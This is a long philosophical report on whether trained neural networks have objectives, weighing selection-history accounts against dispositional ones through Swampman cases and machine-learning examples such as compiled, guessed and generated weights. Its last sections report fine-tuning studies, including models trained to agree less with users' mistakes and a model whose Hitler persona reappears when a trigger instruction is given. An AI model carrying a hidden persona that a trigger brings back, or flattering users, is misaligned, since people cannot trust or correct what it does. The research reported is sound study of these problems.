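The weights of a network determine only its narrow dispositions. Reaching lamps is a wide disposition, so the difficulty also arises for objectives, much as Hundertmark's dilemma about standard conditions did. But it doesn't separate the duplicate from the corridor agent, because the two networks will behave identically whichever corridors we choose. If Millikan's argument succeeds, present dispositions determine no objective for either network. Showing that training gives the corridor agent an objective takes a further argument.

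In "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996), Neander points out that biologists define a species by descent, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. She thinks philosophers shouldn't interfere with that definition. Millikan agrees about the biology but thinks one still has to show why it matters. Neander also denies that Swampman could make up for his missing ancestry by learning. According to Lalor, she thinks he could only "replica-learn", acquiring replica-beliefs and replica-desires, because genuine learning needs standards that evolution supplied.

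That reply also applies to the corridor agent, which has no evolutionary ancestry either. Its training would then be only replica-learning, and it would have no more claim to a function than the duplicate has. To avoid this conclusion, an etiologist about networks must hold either that training can confer functions by itself or that functions come from the engineers' purposes. If training is enough, then training the duplicate can give it functions too, as on Shea's account.

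### Dretske's car and a broken network

Fred Dretske thought that selection could give a state its content, and he defended this view with an example that involves no mind. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* summarises his theory as holding that all mental facts are facts about what states represent, which are in turn facts about what information those states have the function of carrying. In "Absent Qualia" (1996), Dretske imagines that a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel, a case Dan Ryder retells in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. The duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't have the function of indicating the fuel level, so it doesn't represent that level, even though its pointer moves just as the original's does. Dretske expects readers to agree about the gauge and invites them to judge Swampman in the same way.

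The example is more persuasive if both pointers stick at half. A mechanic would call Dretske's gauge broken, but nobody meant the other one to show anything. Lalor describes a similar case in which a man has a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him forms. Something is wrong with the man but not with the duplicate, because the duplicate's heart isn't supposed to do anything. We could compare the duplicate's heart with a healthy human one, but we could equally compare it with the heart of an invented species for which a blocked artery is normal.

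Suppose that coin tosses happen to produce a file identical to the corridor agent's after the faulty disk has damaged it. The trained network is defective, but the coin-toss network looks like another random network that does nothing useful, and few people would say that it is trying and failing to reach anything. Ryder describes a comparable case, a "Swampwoman" who resembles Millikan but whose brain is a poor match for her surroundings. He says we aren't inclined to attribute many false beliefs to her, though we would attribute them to Millikan if her own brain became scrambled in the same way.

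So intuitions about duplicates don't all favour the dispositional account. A working duplicate seems to have the original's objective, but history seems to matter when the duplicate is broken. A dispositionalist can point out that only the trained network has lost an objective, but that doesn't explain the intuition that the trained network still *ought* to reach something.

The car example is less useful for judging the working duplicate. A gauge doesn't aim at anything, so agreement about what it represents doesn't show that a network which reliably finds lamps lacks an aim. The gauge would also acquire a use as soon as somebody drove the car and relied on it.

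### Ryder's attempt to explain the intuition away

Ryder himself concedes as much to Swampman as possible but denies that Swampman's thoughts can be true or false. He starts with a machine that makes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and casts a plastic model from it. If the object is a hat, the model represents that particular hat because it was the template, and represents its shape but not its colour because the machine is designed to copy shapes. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. Ryder holds that the cerebral cortex works similarly, building internal models from regularities that have imprinted themselves on it. Nothing ever imprinted itself on Swampman's brain, so its cells don't represent anything, not even the colour red.

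However, Swampman's brain happens to match his surroundings, just as a rock might happen to have the same layout as Davidson's house. A hiker who found the rock could use it to work out where a wall is. Observers can similarly use the brain's match with its surroundings to assign "pragmatic" contents to Swampman's states, and then explain his behaviour much as they would explain Davidson's.

Ryder adds that Swampman can still have beliefs and desires, because a state's causal role determines whether it is a belief or a desire. Someone with an internal model of a kitchen sink can use the model to work out the water's temperature from the positions of the taps, or to work out which positions would produce a desired temperature. The first use corresponds to belief and the second to desire. Swampman's brain can use its models in both ways, although the resulting states have no determinate content.

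This part of the reply is about desire, but it extends easily to objectives. If the duplicate plans its routes, it may have a state with the causal role of a desire, but on Ryder's view that state isn't determinately a desire for lamps, exits or anything else. Calling it an objective is odd, since an objective is normally to do something in particular. Engineers could assign the state the pragmatic content "reach the lamp" and would then predict the duplicate's steps as well as they predict the corridor agent's. But that content depends only on present facts, so it gives a dispositionalist most of what they wanted.

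Templates also seem to give a different answer from selection for the trained agent. Lamplight shaped the brightness group during training, so by analogy with the hat, the group should represent lamps. But the agent was rewarded at exits, so an etiologist says training selected the group for reaching exits. Even someone who insists on history therefore has to choose which part of it matters. Ryder accepts that his reply depends on his theory of the cortex, or on another with the same main features, and either might be wrong.

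### Whether it matters that Swampman is imaginary

David Papineau compares Swampman with XYZ, Hilary Putnam's imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't made of H₂O. Chemists don't regard XYZ as a counterexample to their account of water, because it would only be fake water. Similarly, if selection is the underlying nature of representation, as H₂O is of water, then Swampman merely resembles a thinker and isn't a counterexample to the selection account.

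The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this reply. Millikan and Neander hold that Swampman would not have thoughts about anything. In 2001 Papineau allowed that Swampman might have such thoughts, but held that this wouldn't matter, because his theory was about what representation is in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Peter Schulte objects that someone who claims to reduce thought to selection can't allow that a thinker could exist without it. The encyclopedia reports that other critics point to actual cases that resemble Swampman, or argue that for all we know there could be some.

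By 2022 Papineau had concluded more firmly that Swampman definitely wouldn't represent anything. He now argued from why members of a natural kind share many features. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks because catching insects in flight exposed them to similar selection. Systems that represent also share many features, such as recognising the same thing from different angles and adjusting their responses through learning, although they evolved separately many times. Papineau concluded that selection explains why these features occur together and is therefore the essence of representation. Schulte had objected that only something inside a system can explain how it now works. Papineau replied that an essence only has to explain why the features cluster across the whole kind, not how they arise in each member. He also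 conceded that history might add little to our understanding of how representation operates today.

Extending the argument to objectives would start from what separately trained networks have in common. For example, many of them return to the same outcome after a detour and reach it from new starting points. Similar training explains why these features occur together in so many networks, so perhaps having an objective just means being the product of such a process.

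Papineau's argument depends on Swampman's being imaginary. He grants that if there were plenty of swamp creatures, scientists could not have found that selection is common to everything that represents. The argument is less secure for networks, because anyone can write any numbers into a file. This doesn't by itself produce a chance duplicate of a network with 1,000 weights. If an engineer writes in weights to make a figure find lamps, the engineer's purpose can give the network a derived function. But very small networks do have chance duplicates. If the one-weight network that learned to multiply its input by 3 stores its weight in 8 bits, a random draw will match it once in 256 tries on average. Matching a network with three such weights takes about 17 million tries on average, which a laptop could make within minutes.

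The objection that the duplicates are merely imaginary therefore fails for these small networks. One could still say that the duplicates are too simple to have objectives, or too few to affect what explains the features of the whole kind. The second answer makes the theory depend on how people happen to produce networks. If most capable networks came from some process that was neither training nor design, selection would no longer explain what they had in common. Millikan's position is safer because she can say of an actual file what she says of Swampman, that it has no function until something gives it one.

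The argument from kinds also has a problem with the case in which two teams reward different things. Both networks come from training, so both belong to the proposed kind, and the argument gives no reason to assign them different objectives. To distinguish their objectives, an etiologist must appeal to the details of each history.

Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp*, agrees with Millikan that Swampman is a poor example from which to work out the nature of representation, but defends using him to test what scientific explanations rely on. Experimenters similarly show toads cardboard shapes to find out which features of prey they respond to, and the shapes are useful even though they aren't prey. Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would use the same methods, and their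 models of how their subject remembers or finds his way would be equally successful. He concludes that these explanations don't depend on selection history, so a definition of representation that fits the concept's role in them shouldn't mention that history.

If one laboratory received the corridor agent's file and another received the duplicate's, no examination of the files could show which was which. Both laboratories could trace how the brightness group steers the figure and predict its turns in a new corridor. As with Sebastián's Randoman, an etiologist could still use objectives to explain how a network got its weights, since Richmond sets that kind of question aside.

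### What a complete description of the weights leaves open

Suppose someone had a complete description of the corridor agent, including its architecture, all 1,000 weights, the part each group of neurons plays and the output for every possible camera image. On the etiological view, this description wouldn't fix the agent's objective, because it would be equally true of the coin-toss network, which has no objective, and of the other team's network, whose objective is to reach lamps. Studying the weights more closely wouldn't help, because all three networks have the same weights. The description would also have to include a fact about the past, such as which position the reward program read.

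The same holds for Shea's task functions, which also depend on how a system came to do what it does. On the dispositional view, by contrast, the description is enough to determine the objective once we specify the body and corridors to which the objective is relative.

An etiologist can accept this consequence and still treat the weights as strong evidence that some training took place, and perhaps of what kind. But on this view, two people could download identical files from the two teams, run them on identical machines and own networks with different objectives. If the teams had lost their records, neither owner could tell which objective their network had by examining it or watching where the figure went.

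## Real networks whose weights were not reached by gradient descent

Nobody has duplicated a trained network by chance, except for toy networks with a handful of weights. But engineers can get working weights without gradient descent. They write the weights by hand, draw them at random and test them, cut them out of larger random networks, or have another network produce them. The dispositional account treats all these networks alike, since on that account a network's objective depends only on what the network now does. Versions of the etiological account give different verdicts on them, because each method leaves out a different part of ordinary training.

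### Weights written by people and compilers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It uses no training data and no loss. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with layers that work on each position separately. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly correspond to these two kinds of layer. The compiler lays the program out as a graph of operations and computes which values each operation can produce. It then turns each operation into a block of weights, using a library of hand-engineered designs. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own place in the network's working memory and writes out the weights.

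One of their programs computes the share of letters so far that are x's. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the next layer averages the marks. The working memory holds 14 numbers at each position: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the result. Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers, always starting with attention, so this network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

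On the dispositional account, the network's function is to compute the share of x's, because it does so for any text short enough to fit. Several versions of the etiological account give it the same function, although nothing selected the weights. Larry Wright meant his two clauses to cover things people design. The two working layers are there because they find the share of x's or, more strictly, because Tracr's builders foresaw that they would. The idle layers are there only because the format requires them, so they have no function.

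The first network that Tracr makes from a new program isn't a copy of any earlier network, but it can have a derived function in Millikan's sense. People keep and copy Tracr because it turns programs into networks that do what the programs describe, so each network's derived function is to do what its program describes. The network also has a function on Shea's account, because somebody designed it to produce an outcome that it produces robustly. It has none on Neander's account, even if training can take the place of natural selection, because no process favoured these weights over others for what they did.

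Derived functions can conflict here, as they did when the engineer typed in the fountain's position. Suppose a programmer wants to count x's but types "y". The network then derives one function, counting y's, from the compiler and another, counting x's, from the programmer.

Lindner and colleagues note that training could in principle arrive at weights like Tracr's. If it did, the compiled network would be an untrained duplicate of the trained one, though not a Swampman, because it has a designer.

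Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. In the "trained" category, a general-purpose method must learn the weights from data, whereas in the "hand-coded" category people work them out analytically. Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained a network with 57 learned weights from a random start, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. A hand-coded network could add just as well. Both networks would have the function of adding on the dispositional account, but only the trained one would have it on an account that requires selection.

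### Weights written by language models

*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an online essay, claims that nobody can write a network's weights by hand and that nothing suggests anyone ever will. That still seems right for a large language model, but people have handwritten the weights of small transformers, and by late 2026 language models were writing weights too. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave leading language models the description and source code of a game and asked for the weights of a network that plays it. The models seem to have worked out a strategy as a set of rules, decided what each unit should compute and then chosen weights to match. The weights into the second layer were in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which made its units behave like on/off switches.

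In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model turns a plain-language specification into a Python program that builds the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) also lets the language model choose the network's structure, and the finished network gets no gradient training. The agent in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) writes new capabilities into the weights of an existing language model.

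In *Spec2Weights*, Lehmann (2026) had language models turn the rules of games into compact networks, then trained the same architectures from scratch. The trained networks did far worse. Some written networks may therefore have no counterpart that anyone could easily train. If so, the question of what training selected them for has no answer, even a hypothetical one, though they still play the game.

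It is harder to say who designed these networks. The person who asked for a network that wins the game wanted it to win but did not choose its strategy or weights. The language model produced both, but whether it has purposes of its own is part of the dispute. This matters less on Millikan's theory, because developers fine-tuned the language model to carry out requests, so whatever it writes can inherit the function of doing what the person asked. Shea's design condition, however, requires someone's intention, and the only uncontroversial intention here is that of the person, who may never have looked at the weights.

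### Weights drawn at random and then tested

Guess-and-check is the method closest to coin-tossing. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew whole sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly, then kept that set unchanged. The slides of their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the set-up. The network was LeNet, an early image-recognition design with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn between −1 and 1. The task was to sort images into two classes, such as two handwritten digits, using 2 to 32 training images.

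This is feasible because the draw has to match only a few answers. If each label were a coin toss, a draw would get all 16 images right once in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ tries on average. Matching the corridor agent's whole file this way would be infeasible.

Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, even though a network could fit 16 training images and still get nearly all others wrong. They proposed that weight settings that fit the training data and also work on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than settings that fit only the training data. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis.

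Later work weakened the comparison. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated it in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, with 2,000 networks of each kind and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, gradient descent reached 83.6 per cent on new images and guessing reached 82.8. But starting weights that large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss is tiny and gradient descent almost stops. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while guessing did no better than before.

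Guessing is too slow for more than a few dozen images. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore estimated what it would find. They used a random walk through networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and measured how many of the settings that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on new data. For their smallest network, which sorted handwritten digits into ten classes, the results were:

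| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap narrowed as the data grew for most of their networks, though not at every step.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why random weights generalise. If a small network explains the data, a larger one can reproduce the small network's function in a vast number of ways, so most large networks that fit enough data behave much like the small one. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also attributes generalisation to the architecture, because networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions.

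Guess-and-check discards networks that fail a test but doesn't shape the one it keeps, so Cummins's argument against explaining structures by selection fits it much better than it fitted gradient descent. The test explains why the engineers kept this network rather than one of the thousands they deleted, but not why any of its weights has the value it has.

The kept network has a function under Wright's clauses, since it is there because it classified the training images correctly. A group of neurons inside it also has a function if the network would have failed the test without that group. The same holds on Shea's account, provided that the network handles a range of images. Shea's bench machine learned where to stop in much the same way.

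On Millikan's account, the guessed network has no direct function because it isn't a copy of anything. Oddly, if an engineer copies the file because the network passed, the copy does have one. The original can have at most a derived function, from a search program that people keep because it finds good classifiers. The original also fails Garson's requirement of a population whose members affect one another's chances, because each draw passes or fails regardless of the others.

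### Random search around trained weights

Guess-and-check becomes practical for large language models when it starts from a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 variants of a model already trained to predict text by adding random noise to its weights. They scored every variant on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and answered each new problem by majority vote among them. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. When they started from an untrained model, the results stayed near zero at every size they tried.

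Gan and Isola take the results to mean that experts at many tasks lie close to a large model's trained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a smaller search of 300 variants per model. On school mathematics problems, it found variants with lasting gains in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the variants it kept still helped on new problems.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that they come from nearby experts. They left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to the model's score for each possible token. They then selected the best sets of these numbers and combined the resulting answers by vote. This raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while adding noise to the weights, with the same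 number of draws, raised it to 74.7 per cent.

The search resembles the version of the thought experiment in which noise replaces the last update and happens to match it. The difference is that the engineers keep the noise because it helped. An etiologist can easily grant these networks a function, because most of their history is ordinary training and the last step is selection on the task. The variants also compete for 50 places, which fits Garson's theory.

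In the version with frozen weights, though, the engineers select only the added numbers. The network keeps whatever function it had before, and the new function belongs to the numbers or to the voting group of 50. Before crediting the network with a function, an etiologist has to find out what the selection kept.

### Random weights with selected connections

In "What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues left every weight in a large network at its random starting value. They gave each connection a score, ran the network with only the highest-scoring connections, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the resulting smaller network matched a well-known network trained in the usual way.

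Gradient descent partly determined these weights, since removing a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero. The method amounts to training in which each weight can take only two values, zero or its random initial value. The strength of each remaining connection is due to chance, but the connection remains because it was selected. This closely resembles Garson's example of connections between nerve cells. The case also satisfies Wright's clauses, and it satisfies Millikan's if each round's set of connections counts as a copy of the last, as the weights did in ordinary training.

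Eran Malach and colleagues proved in the same year that a large enough random network contains a smaller one that does roughly what any given trained network does. Such a network would almost certainly contain a close imitation of the corridor agent, which no one had selected or designed. The imitation wouldn't control the network's output, because the surrounding connections would overwhelm its effect. Like Demski's "1+1=2" in the dust, it is only a pattern that someone could pick out. A dispositionalist can say that the whole network isn't disposed to reach lamps, but that this part of it would be if someone removed the rest. Finding the part takes a search, though, and a search that scores candidates on the task is itself a form of selection.

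### Weights produced by another network

*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* traces the idea of networks that produce weights for other networks to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1992 described a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, whose outputs serve as the weights of a second, "fast" network. Researchers have called such weight-producing networks hypernetworks since 2016. In 2021 Boris Knyazev and colleagues trained one that takes a description of an architecture and returns all its weights in under a second. The training loss measured how well the resulting networks classified images. For ResNet-50, an architecture not included in its training, the hypernetwork produced about 24 million weights. With those weights, ResNet-50 correctly classified 60 per cent of small photographs in a ten-class test, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing, though ordinary training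 does far better.

Text-to-LoRA, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues published in 2025, is a hypernetwork that takes a description of a task in a sentence or two and generates a small set of extra weights that adapts a language model to that task. The generated weights also helped the model on tasks that were not in the hypernetwork's training data.

Researchers have also trained diffusion models, which many image generators use, to turn random noise into weights that resemble those of trained networks. In 2025, Boya Zeng and colleagues examined four weight-generating methods and found that they mostly reproduced the networks in their training data, or simple blends of those networks.

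Generated weights inherit a selection history indirectly. A replica of a trained network is a copy in Millikan's broad sense, so it has the same direct function as the original. A network for a new architecture or task has no such function, because nothing like it has succeeded at anything before. Millikan designed derived functions for such cases. A chameleon's skin can have the function of matching a background on which no chameleon has ever sat, because the mechanism that colours it was selected for matching whatever is there. Similarly, the hypernetwork was selected for producing weights that do what the description specifies, so the weights it generates can have that function even when the network is new.

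Wright's first clause fits the new network less well, because the network exists as a result of the success of the hypernetwork's earlier products and has done nothing itself. On Shea's account, the new network probably has a function, since learning from feedback explains why it classifies images correctly, but that learning took place in another system.

Suppose engineers train a hypernetwork to generate agents that reach the exit of a corridor, and during training the exit always has a lamp over it. The next agent it generates may walk to lamps from the start, without ever having been in a corridor. On Millikan's account, this agent's function is to reach exits, while on the dispositional account its objective is to reach lamps. The disagreement about the corridor agent therefore also arises for a network that was never trained.

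### How close these cases come to chance

| Case | Selection on the task | Design by a person | Etiological accounts that grant a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled or hand-coded weights | No | Yes | Wright; Millikan (derived); Shea |
| Weights written by a language model | Not of the weights themselves | Of the request only | Millikan (derived); Wright and Shea if someone counts as the designer |
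| Guess-and-check | Yes, of finished networks | Of the test and architecture | Wright; Shea; Millikan for later copies |
| Search around trained weights | Yes, after ordinary training | Of the test and architecture | All, if the selection acts on the weights |
| Pruned random networks | Yes, of connections | Of the test and architecture | Wright; Garson; probably Millikan and Shea |
| Generated weights | Yes, of the generator | Of the generator's task | Millikan; probably Shea; Wright doubtful |
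| A random draw before any test | No | Of the architecture only | None |

Only the last row resembles the coin-toss duplicate, and every run of guess-and-check briefly contains a network of this kind. Between the final draw and the test, the winning network already sorts the images correctly, but nothing has selected it yet. Its useful disposition arose entirely by chance, though it isn't a duplicate, since no trained network is known to have those weights. On Wright's account, it gains a function when it passes the test.

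Engineers could avoid selecting on the task by comparing each randomly drawn network with the corridor agent's file and keeping an exact match. The match would arise by luck, but the engineers would keep it for its weights, and those weights would matter only because training had produced them in the corridor agent.

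## Whether either account picks out a single objective

So far, this report has taken the corridor agent's objective to be reaching exits on the etiological account and reaching lamps on the dispositional account. Each verdict assumes that its account picks out a single objective. But a lamp hung over every exit during training, so an etiologist needs a reason to say that training selected the agent for reaching exits rather than lamps. A dispositionalist has a similar problem, because different objectives can lead the agent to take exactly the same steps.

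### The frog and the fly

Jerry Fodor raised the first difficulty for teleosemantics in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). His example is the frog discussed earlier, which snaps at small dark things. Where frogs evolved, those things were nearly always flies. A teleosemanticist might say that the brain state behind the snap represents a fly, because selection favoured frogs for catching flies. Fodor replies that one could equally say that selection favoured them for snapping at small dark things in a place where those were usually flies. Both descriptions fit the frogs' selection history, so we can't tell from that history whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

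Fodor's argument was about what a state represents, but it carries over to objectives fairly easily because its main premise is about selection. In the training corridors, every run that ended at an exit also ended under a lamp.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem for the crude theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause a certain belief in Joan, but a small fox could cause it too. If one does, the theory implies that her belief was always about "a cat or a small fox", so she hasn't made a mistake. One remedy is to consider only situations in which nothing but the right cause could produce the state. The training corridors include no such situation for exits, because the lamp was always present with the exit.

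Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) offers the etiologist some help. Sober describes a toy containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so after shaking, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because a ball's size lets it through and its colour makes no difference. Similarly, the corridor agent's reward program compared the figure's position with the exit's and took no input about lamps. If a lamp had hung elsewhere, the reward would still have come at the exit. Training therefore selected an agent that walks to lamps, but selected it for reaching exits.

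This doesn't fully answer Fodor, because the colour in Sober's toy has no effect, while both properties the frog might be targeting do. Being small and dark sets off the snap, and being food nourishes the frog. In the corridor, the lamp's light makes the figure turn, and reaching the exit brings the reward. These are links in one causal chain, and both help explain why the agent has its weights.

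Teleosemanticists have replied by choosing a link. Millikan chooses a late one, because the parts of the frog that use the signal can do their job only if the frog catches food. On her view, the signal is therefore about food. Neander, in "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), chooses an early link. She imagines a mutation that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope live on higher ground, where there is more to eat in the dry season. She argues that selection favoured the mutation for all these effects, but that a part's own function is the most immediate of them. On her view, the function of the frog's detector is to detect small dark moving things.

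An etiologist about objectives could use both replies. The brightness group's own function would be to locate bright things, and the whole agent's function would be to reach exits, because the chain that led to reward ended there. But the end of the chain can also be described in more than one way. The program compared the figure's coordinates with two numbers in a file, which gave the exit's position in every training corridor. If builders moved an exit and nobody corrected the file, the reward would still come at the old spot. So by Sober's test, training selected for reaching the coordinates in the file. Appealing to what the engineers wanted gives only a derived function, as with the mistyped fountain.

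Other networks learn from labels, with no reward program to examine. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network that learns to give credit scores from millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. They ask what makes its output mean that an applicant is a poor risk. The labels help even less than the reward program did in identifying the network's aim, because they record what the assessors decided in those cases but not the right score for a case unlike any of them.

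### Two signals and one loss

A very small model illustrates how little the loss and data settle. Suppose that engineers train a network on labelled junctions, where the label gives the turning that leads to the exit. The network receives an exit signal $s$, which is 1 if the exit is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. It also receives a lamp signal of $3s$, because the lamp is easier to see. It has one weight for each signal and turns right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

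$$z = w_{\text{exit}}\,s + w_{\text{lamp}}\,(3s)$$

At every training junction, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with $m = w_{\text{exit}} + 3w_{\text{lamp}}$. If $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the wrong turning, the gradient is $-p$ for the exit weight and $-3p$ for the lamp weight. Each update therefore raises the lamp weight three times as much as the exit weight.

Suppose both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1. The network is then equally likely to turn either way, so $p$ is 0.5, and the first update moves the weights to 0.05 and 0.15. After about 150 updates they reach 0.5 and 1.5, and the network takes the correct turning 99.3 per cent of the time. When the exit is on the right, the output is 5. The exit signal contributes 0.5 and the lamp signal contributes 4.5, nine tenths of the total. If the engineers leave the exit on the right but hang the lamp on the left,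 the output is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the network turns towards the lamp 98.2 per cent of the time.

Nothing in the loss or the data required this result. Any two weights for which $w_{\text{exit}} + 3w_{\text{lamp}} = 5$ give the same outputs in training, and therefore the same loss:

| Exit weight | Lamp weight | Output in training, exit on the right | Output with the lamp moved to the left | Turns towards |
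|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Exit |
| 4.1 | 0.3 | 5 | 3.2 | Exit |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | −4 | Lamp |
| 0 | 1.67 | 5 | −5 | Lamp |

Gradient descent ends at the third row because it started with both weights at zero. If the exit weight had started at 4 and the lamp weight at 0, it would have ended at the second row, and the network would turn towards the exit. The result also depends on the units. If the engineers had measured the lamp's brightness on a scale that made its signal $s/3$, the exit signal would have supplied nine tenths of the output.

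### Whether an etiologist may use the updates

The record of updates contains more information than the loss and data. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the step size times the sum of the squared gradients, which here are $p^2$ for the exit weight and $9p^2$ for the lamp weight. The change in the lamp weight therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement at every small step. An etiologist could conclude that training selected the network for following the lamp. The account allows this conclusion because the updates are part of the selection history.

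However, if the updates make the lamp the objective, then walking to a misplaced lamp counts as success. The etiologist then loses the independent standard that was supposed to justify looking at the network's past.

The updates also don't always match the finished network. In the run where the exit weight started at 4, the updates favoured the lamp just as strongly, yet the network turns towards the exit. An etiologist who read the objective off the updates would have to call the lamp this network's objective, even though the labels marked the exit. Counting the starting weights would avoid this result, but training didn't select those.

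A third problem comes from the two teams with different reward programs. Since their updates were identical, only the programs could give their networks different objectives. But for the original team's agent, the program implies that the objective is the exit, while the updates may well imply that it is the lamp. It seems better to say that the updates explain how the network came to succeed and the program defines what counted as success. The etiologist can then keep the exit as the objective, at least where a program checked for it.

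### The same answers under different instructions

Experiments from 2025 raise a related problem for real language models. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took school mathematics problems and had another model rewrite the worked answers in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these answers in three separate runs. The runs differed only in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each question. Afterwards the researchers replaced it with a neutral instruction that asked the model to be concise, and counted the answers that showed only one of the two habits:

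| System prompt in training | English, in capitals | Spanish, without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The model with the ordinary prompt learned both habits together. The model instructed to speak Spanish mostly answered in capitalised English, although its training data contained no such answers. The size of the effect depends on the test, and when the neutral instruction was just "You are a helpful assistant", that model answered in capitalised English only 35 per cent of the time.

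Tan and colleagues suggest that if the model already speaks Spanish because the prompt tells it to, speaking Spanish adds little to the loss, so the updates do little to make it a general habit. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away", because the prompt already accounts for the trait.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, offer a rough formula for this. Let $T^*$ be how strongly the training answers show a trait and $T_s$ how strongly the model shows it before training when it receives the instruction. The change in the trait when the instruction is absent is then approximately

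$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ measures how well the effect of training carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose that all the training answers are in Spanish, that the instruction alone makes the model speak Spanish 95 per cent of the time, and that $k$ is 1. Training then adds only 5 percentage points of Spanish. When Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on 32 combinations of traits and instructions, $k$ came out close to 1, and a little lower for large effects.

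One of their experiments closely resembles the corridor example. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. They reversed this pattern for the test, which is like moving the lamp. Ordinary training hurt test accuracy because the model relied on ambiance. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category score higher made it rely on ambiance much less afterwards, and the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that mentioned food or shoe size did much worse.

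These studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed answers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a later finding by Wong and colleagues that the method gave only partial protection in reinforcement learning. It also cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to using any fixed prompt in training. Using a fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and Wichers both found that irrelevant prompts worked badly.

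### How finely to describe a selection history

The three Spanish runs have the same history if they are described only by their answers and their loss. An etiologist could accept this description, say that training selected all three models for capitalised Spanish, and treat the English answers as departures from that function. But the loss scored each answer as a response to a whole prompt, so it seems arbitrary to leave out the instruction. If the instruction is included, training selected one model for, among other things, speaking Spanish when told to, and its English answers are not failures.

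The description of what training selected for may need much more detail than that. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues told a model during training to behave as though the user's answer was right, so that it would be less inclined to agree with users' mistakes afterwards. The instruction was far less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond". Few people would have thought to include the choice of verb in the description.

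Training with the same data and instructions can also leave two models with different dispositions if their earlier training differed. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they gave only the second stage of training to a fresh model, it answered in German as Bob too.

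The meaning of an instruction also does not reliably limit what a model learns. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with thousands of ordinary answers. The Hitler answers all followed an unusual format, which the tests also asked for. Without an instruction in training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with no system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1 per cent of answers, but restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100 per cent. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters could also restore the persona.

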